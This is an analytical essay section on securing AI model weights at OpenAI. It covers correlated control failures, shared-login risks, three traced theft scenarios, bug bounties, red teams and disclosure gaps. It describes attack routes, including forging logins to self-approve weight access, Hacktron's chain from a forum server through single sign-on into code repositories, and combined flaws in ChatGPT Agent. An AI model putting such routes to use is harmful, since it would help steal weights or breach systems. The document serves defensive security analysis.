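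### What extra controls add

Suppose a thief has to get past a login check, an encrypted file and a limit on outgoing data, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now add a 2% chance of a single event that defeats all three, such as the thief taking over the account of an administrator who manages them all. In the other 98% of cases the old calculation still applies:

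0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098

The chance of total failure is now about 2.1%, roughly 21 times as high as before. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so adding another control of the same kind would barely reduce it.

| Arrangement | Chance that everything fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent controls | 0.10% |
| Three controls and a 2% shared cause | 2.10% |
| Four controls and a 2% shared cause that defeats them all | 2.01% |
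| Three controls and a 1% shared cause | 1.10% |

Brockman writes that OpenAI is designing systems in which a catastrophe would "require multiple independent controls to fail simultaneously". It is hard to show that controls are independent, because a company has little data on how often they fail together. Attackers also look for cases where they do.

The calculation also assumes a single attempt, but a thief can try again. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 100 independent attempts give the thief nearly a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. If the defenders notice half of the failed attempts and lock the thief out when they do, the chance falls to about 0.2%, however many attempts the thief is willing to make. A control that only raises an alarm can therefore be as useful as one that blocks attempts, provided somebody acts on the alarm.

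Attackers can also combine small flaws. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. They looked unexploitable until the centre combined them with another weakness in an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A security team that grades each flaw separately would probably have put off fixing those two.

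### What the controls have in common

The login system is the most likely reason several defences would fail together. In OpenAI's 2024 research network, Microsoft's Azure Entra ID verified users and flagged suspicious logins, and anyone reading stored weights had to authenticate through Azure. OpenAI required several people to approve access to weights, but those people presumably logged in through the same system. An intruder who could forge logins could then request access as one employee and approve it as two others. OpenAI also had its own detection tools, which would provide useful redundancy if they didn't rely on the same login records as Microsoft's.

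Hacktron, a security start-up, demonstrated a milder version on 25 July 2026 under OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*, the researchers first took over the server behind OpenAI's community forum, which ran on another company's software and contained an outdated component. A flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on, which gives users access to many services with one login, then let them act as an OpenAI employee in ChatGPT and Codex. The employee's account was connected to the company's code repositories. Hacktron proposed a harmless change there as proof, stopped, and reported the flaws, which OpenAI reportedly fixed within 14 hours.

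The shared login made the forum a route to private code, though a risk assessment might reasonably have ranked the forum low because it is so far removed from the model weights. OpenAI said in 2024 that several people had to approve changes to its infrastructure code before they took effect. If that layer of defence covered this repository, Hacktron could suggest a malicious change but not install it.

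It makes more sense to keep the single login for ordinary work and require a separate credential for weights, such as a physical security key that a different team issues and can cancel. Giving every system its own login would leave employees with dozens of accounts, and a company that dismissed someone would have to remember to close each one.

Dependence on one chip maker is harder to reduce. A developer that used both a Vera Rubin rack and Sentry would rely on NVIDIA for several layers that look separate, and a theft of NVIDIA's signing keys might affect them all. Apple requires roots of trust from two independent vendors, but few developers could make their suppliers accept this requirement.

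The third shared cause is a group of administrators with too many powers. If the same people can change the key broker's policy, add a destination to the firewall's allowlist and delete logs, a thief needs only one of their accounts. A developer can divide those powers among separate teams with little extra equipment. Repairs then take longer because an engineer has to wait for a colleague in another team, and in an emergency someone will be tempted to restore an account with all the powers.

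### Three attempted thefts

The following table traces three ways to steal weights through OpenAI's measures, assuming the developer has put them all in place.

| Attempt | What should stop it | What should detect it | What remains if the first control fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen researcher account | Network isolation (second measure), with ordinary access approvals | AI that sorts alerts (fifth measure); alarms on the volume of outgoing data | A cap on total outgoing data; trusted computing adds little |
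| A bribed data-centre technician | Physical security (third measure): escorts, two-person rule, ban on devices | Repair and disk records; tamper sensors | Encryption protects a stolen disk, but may not withstand a memory probe |
| An intruder with a provider administrator's account | Trusted computing (first measure) | Access logs and failed attestations; audits (fourth measure), much later | Network limits, if the administrator doesn't control them too |

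Trusted computing does little to help in the first case. If the thief steals the account while the researcher has permission to use the weights, the thief can start a job on one of the developer's own machines. Nothing is wrong with the machine, so it passes attestation, the key broker releases the key, and the job can read the weights just as the researcher's own jobs can.

The developer could close this gap by allowing only fixed, approved programs near the weights. A server that answers customers' questions runs the same code for weeks, so the developer can block it from doing anything except returning answers, and a stolen research account would be of little use there. But researchers write new code every day, and some of it has to read or change the weights, so the restriction would hinder their work. Thiergart and colleagues accept this in their draft standard, where the enclaves run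 only signed code. A lab that doesn't accept it has to rely on expiring permissions and limits on outgoing data.

The bribed technician, by contrast, has access to the hardware but perhaps no account. A stolen disk contains only encrypted files. The TEE.fail memory attack is more dangerous, but it also required control of the host's software. The technician would therefore need an accomplice among the administrators or a stolen account, which makes the defences usefully redundant.

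Trusted computing is most valuable in the third case, because whatever the provider's administrator copies should be encrypted. If a flaw in the CPU breaks that protection, the developer needs a barrier that the same administrator can't remove. A firewall the provider runs might fail along with the host, so the developer should control the limit on outgoing data, or at least have a different company control it. The same goes for logs, since an intruder with enough rights could erase the provider's copy.

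Secrets can also leak through conversations. In October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer and accused him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. According to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026), prosecutors say that meetings there often covered proprietary research and that he had no authority to enter the room. Staff found the device about two days after its suspected installation. Mediafax's *Anchetă FBI după o descoperire suspectă în sediul OpenAI* reports that OpenAI said it had used its own models to work out where the recorder came from, and had so far seen no sign that anyone had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

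These are allegations, and his lawyer stressed that the charge concerns illegal recording, not the theft of trade secrets, according to The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026). If the allegations are true, the door and badge controls failed but detection worked. GPU encryption would not have protected what people said in the room.

### Paying people to break in

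Besides the bug bounty, OpenAI uses penetration tests and red teams. A penetration test covers an agreed set of systems, while a red team imitates a particular attacker pursuing a goal, often over a longer period, and also tests whether the defenders notice the attack.

In June 2024, OpenAI said that "a leading third-party security consultancy" had tested its research environment, and that an internal red team did its own in-depth assessments. In March 2025, OpenAI announced continuous simulated attacks by the security company SpecterOps on its infrastructure, "including corporate, cloud and production environments". OpenAI didn't list the research environment, which holds unreleased model weights, though "cloud" may include it.

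OpenAI started the bug bounty with Bugcrowd and raised the top reward fivefold in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* reported that the programme early on covered cloud resources, plugins and connections to other companies' services, but excluded problems with the models' behaviour. This was a sensible choice for protecting weights, because a thief attacks the systems around the model.

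| Date | Change to the bounty |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Rewards from $200 to $20,000 |
| March 2025 | Maximum raised to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings |
| March 2026 | Separate programme for safety problems, such as agents that leak a user's data |
| November 2026 | Up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products; the $100,000 maximum stays, but bonuses can raise the total to about $172,000 |

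OpenAI set up the safety programme for problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). An attack that hijacks someone's agent qualifies only if it works at least half the time.

In the November change, the increases for ordinary findings matter more than the new maximum. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives one of OpenAI's examples, in which the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. Hacktron had received $6,500 for a chain of flaws that led to OpenAI's internal code, which looks low for such a result. The new maximum gives honest researchers a better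 reason to spend weeks on a difficult target, though a government that wants the weights can still offer more.

OpenAI also searched its own systems for security flaws in a "sprint" involving more than 250 people. *The defender's window is closing* reports that they closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Some of those may already have been in the backlog, but having so many serious issues open at once is a reason to doubt optimistic estimates of how often a single control fails. Follow-up checks found that not all the patches engineers had merged were actually running across OpenAI's machines. A control can therefore look repaired in the records while still broken, and OpenAI has begun to retest fixes after deployment.

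OpenAI is bringing in Cathedral Systems for the next sprint, according to TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*. Cathedral had recently used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems through another company's business software in under 12 hours. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that nobody had accessed source code or weights. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of not disclosing everything it had done, so OpenAI will need clear rules and its own record of the test.

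### What outsiders cannot learn

In its announcements about penetration tests and red teaming, OpenAI never says whether the testers tried to reach model weights, how far they got or how long they went unnoticed. OpenAI reports that it reproduced 19.5% of the sprint's findings in running software, but gives neither the total number of findings nor the systems involved, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the flaws exposed weights.

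Bounty results can't fill this gap, because responsible researchers stop early. Hacktron stopped once it had proved it could reach the code, so its test didn't show whether the controls further in would have held. A red team with permission to continue could find out, but OpenAI doesn't publish those results. The public learned of the break-in from Hacktron, nearly eight weeks after it happened.

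An earlier breach took longer to become public. In 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and took details about the design of its AI. OpenAI told its employees but not the public, who learned of it from the New York Times the following year, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. The intruder didn't reach the systems that held the models' code or users' data, but the case still shows why the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that no breach has occurred.

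OpenAI publishes a list of confirmed CVEs, the public reference numbers for software flaws. Misconfigured firewalls and administrators with too many rights don't normally get CVEs, so the list would omit much of what a red team looks for.

OpenAI has a good reason for some of this secrecy. It withholds the details of how it detects theft because a thief would use them to avoid detection, and a report on an unrepaired flaw would show attackers how to exploit it. But once OpenAI had fixed the flaws, it would give attackers little help by disclosing how long a red team was inside before anyone noticed, or whether the team reached the weights. OpenAI published comparable facts about the Hugging Face incident, including the dates of warnings that its staff had missed. It could do the same for Cathedral's test, which was still in preparation in early November 2026, according to Centrum.cz's *Hackeři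 získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026).
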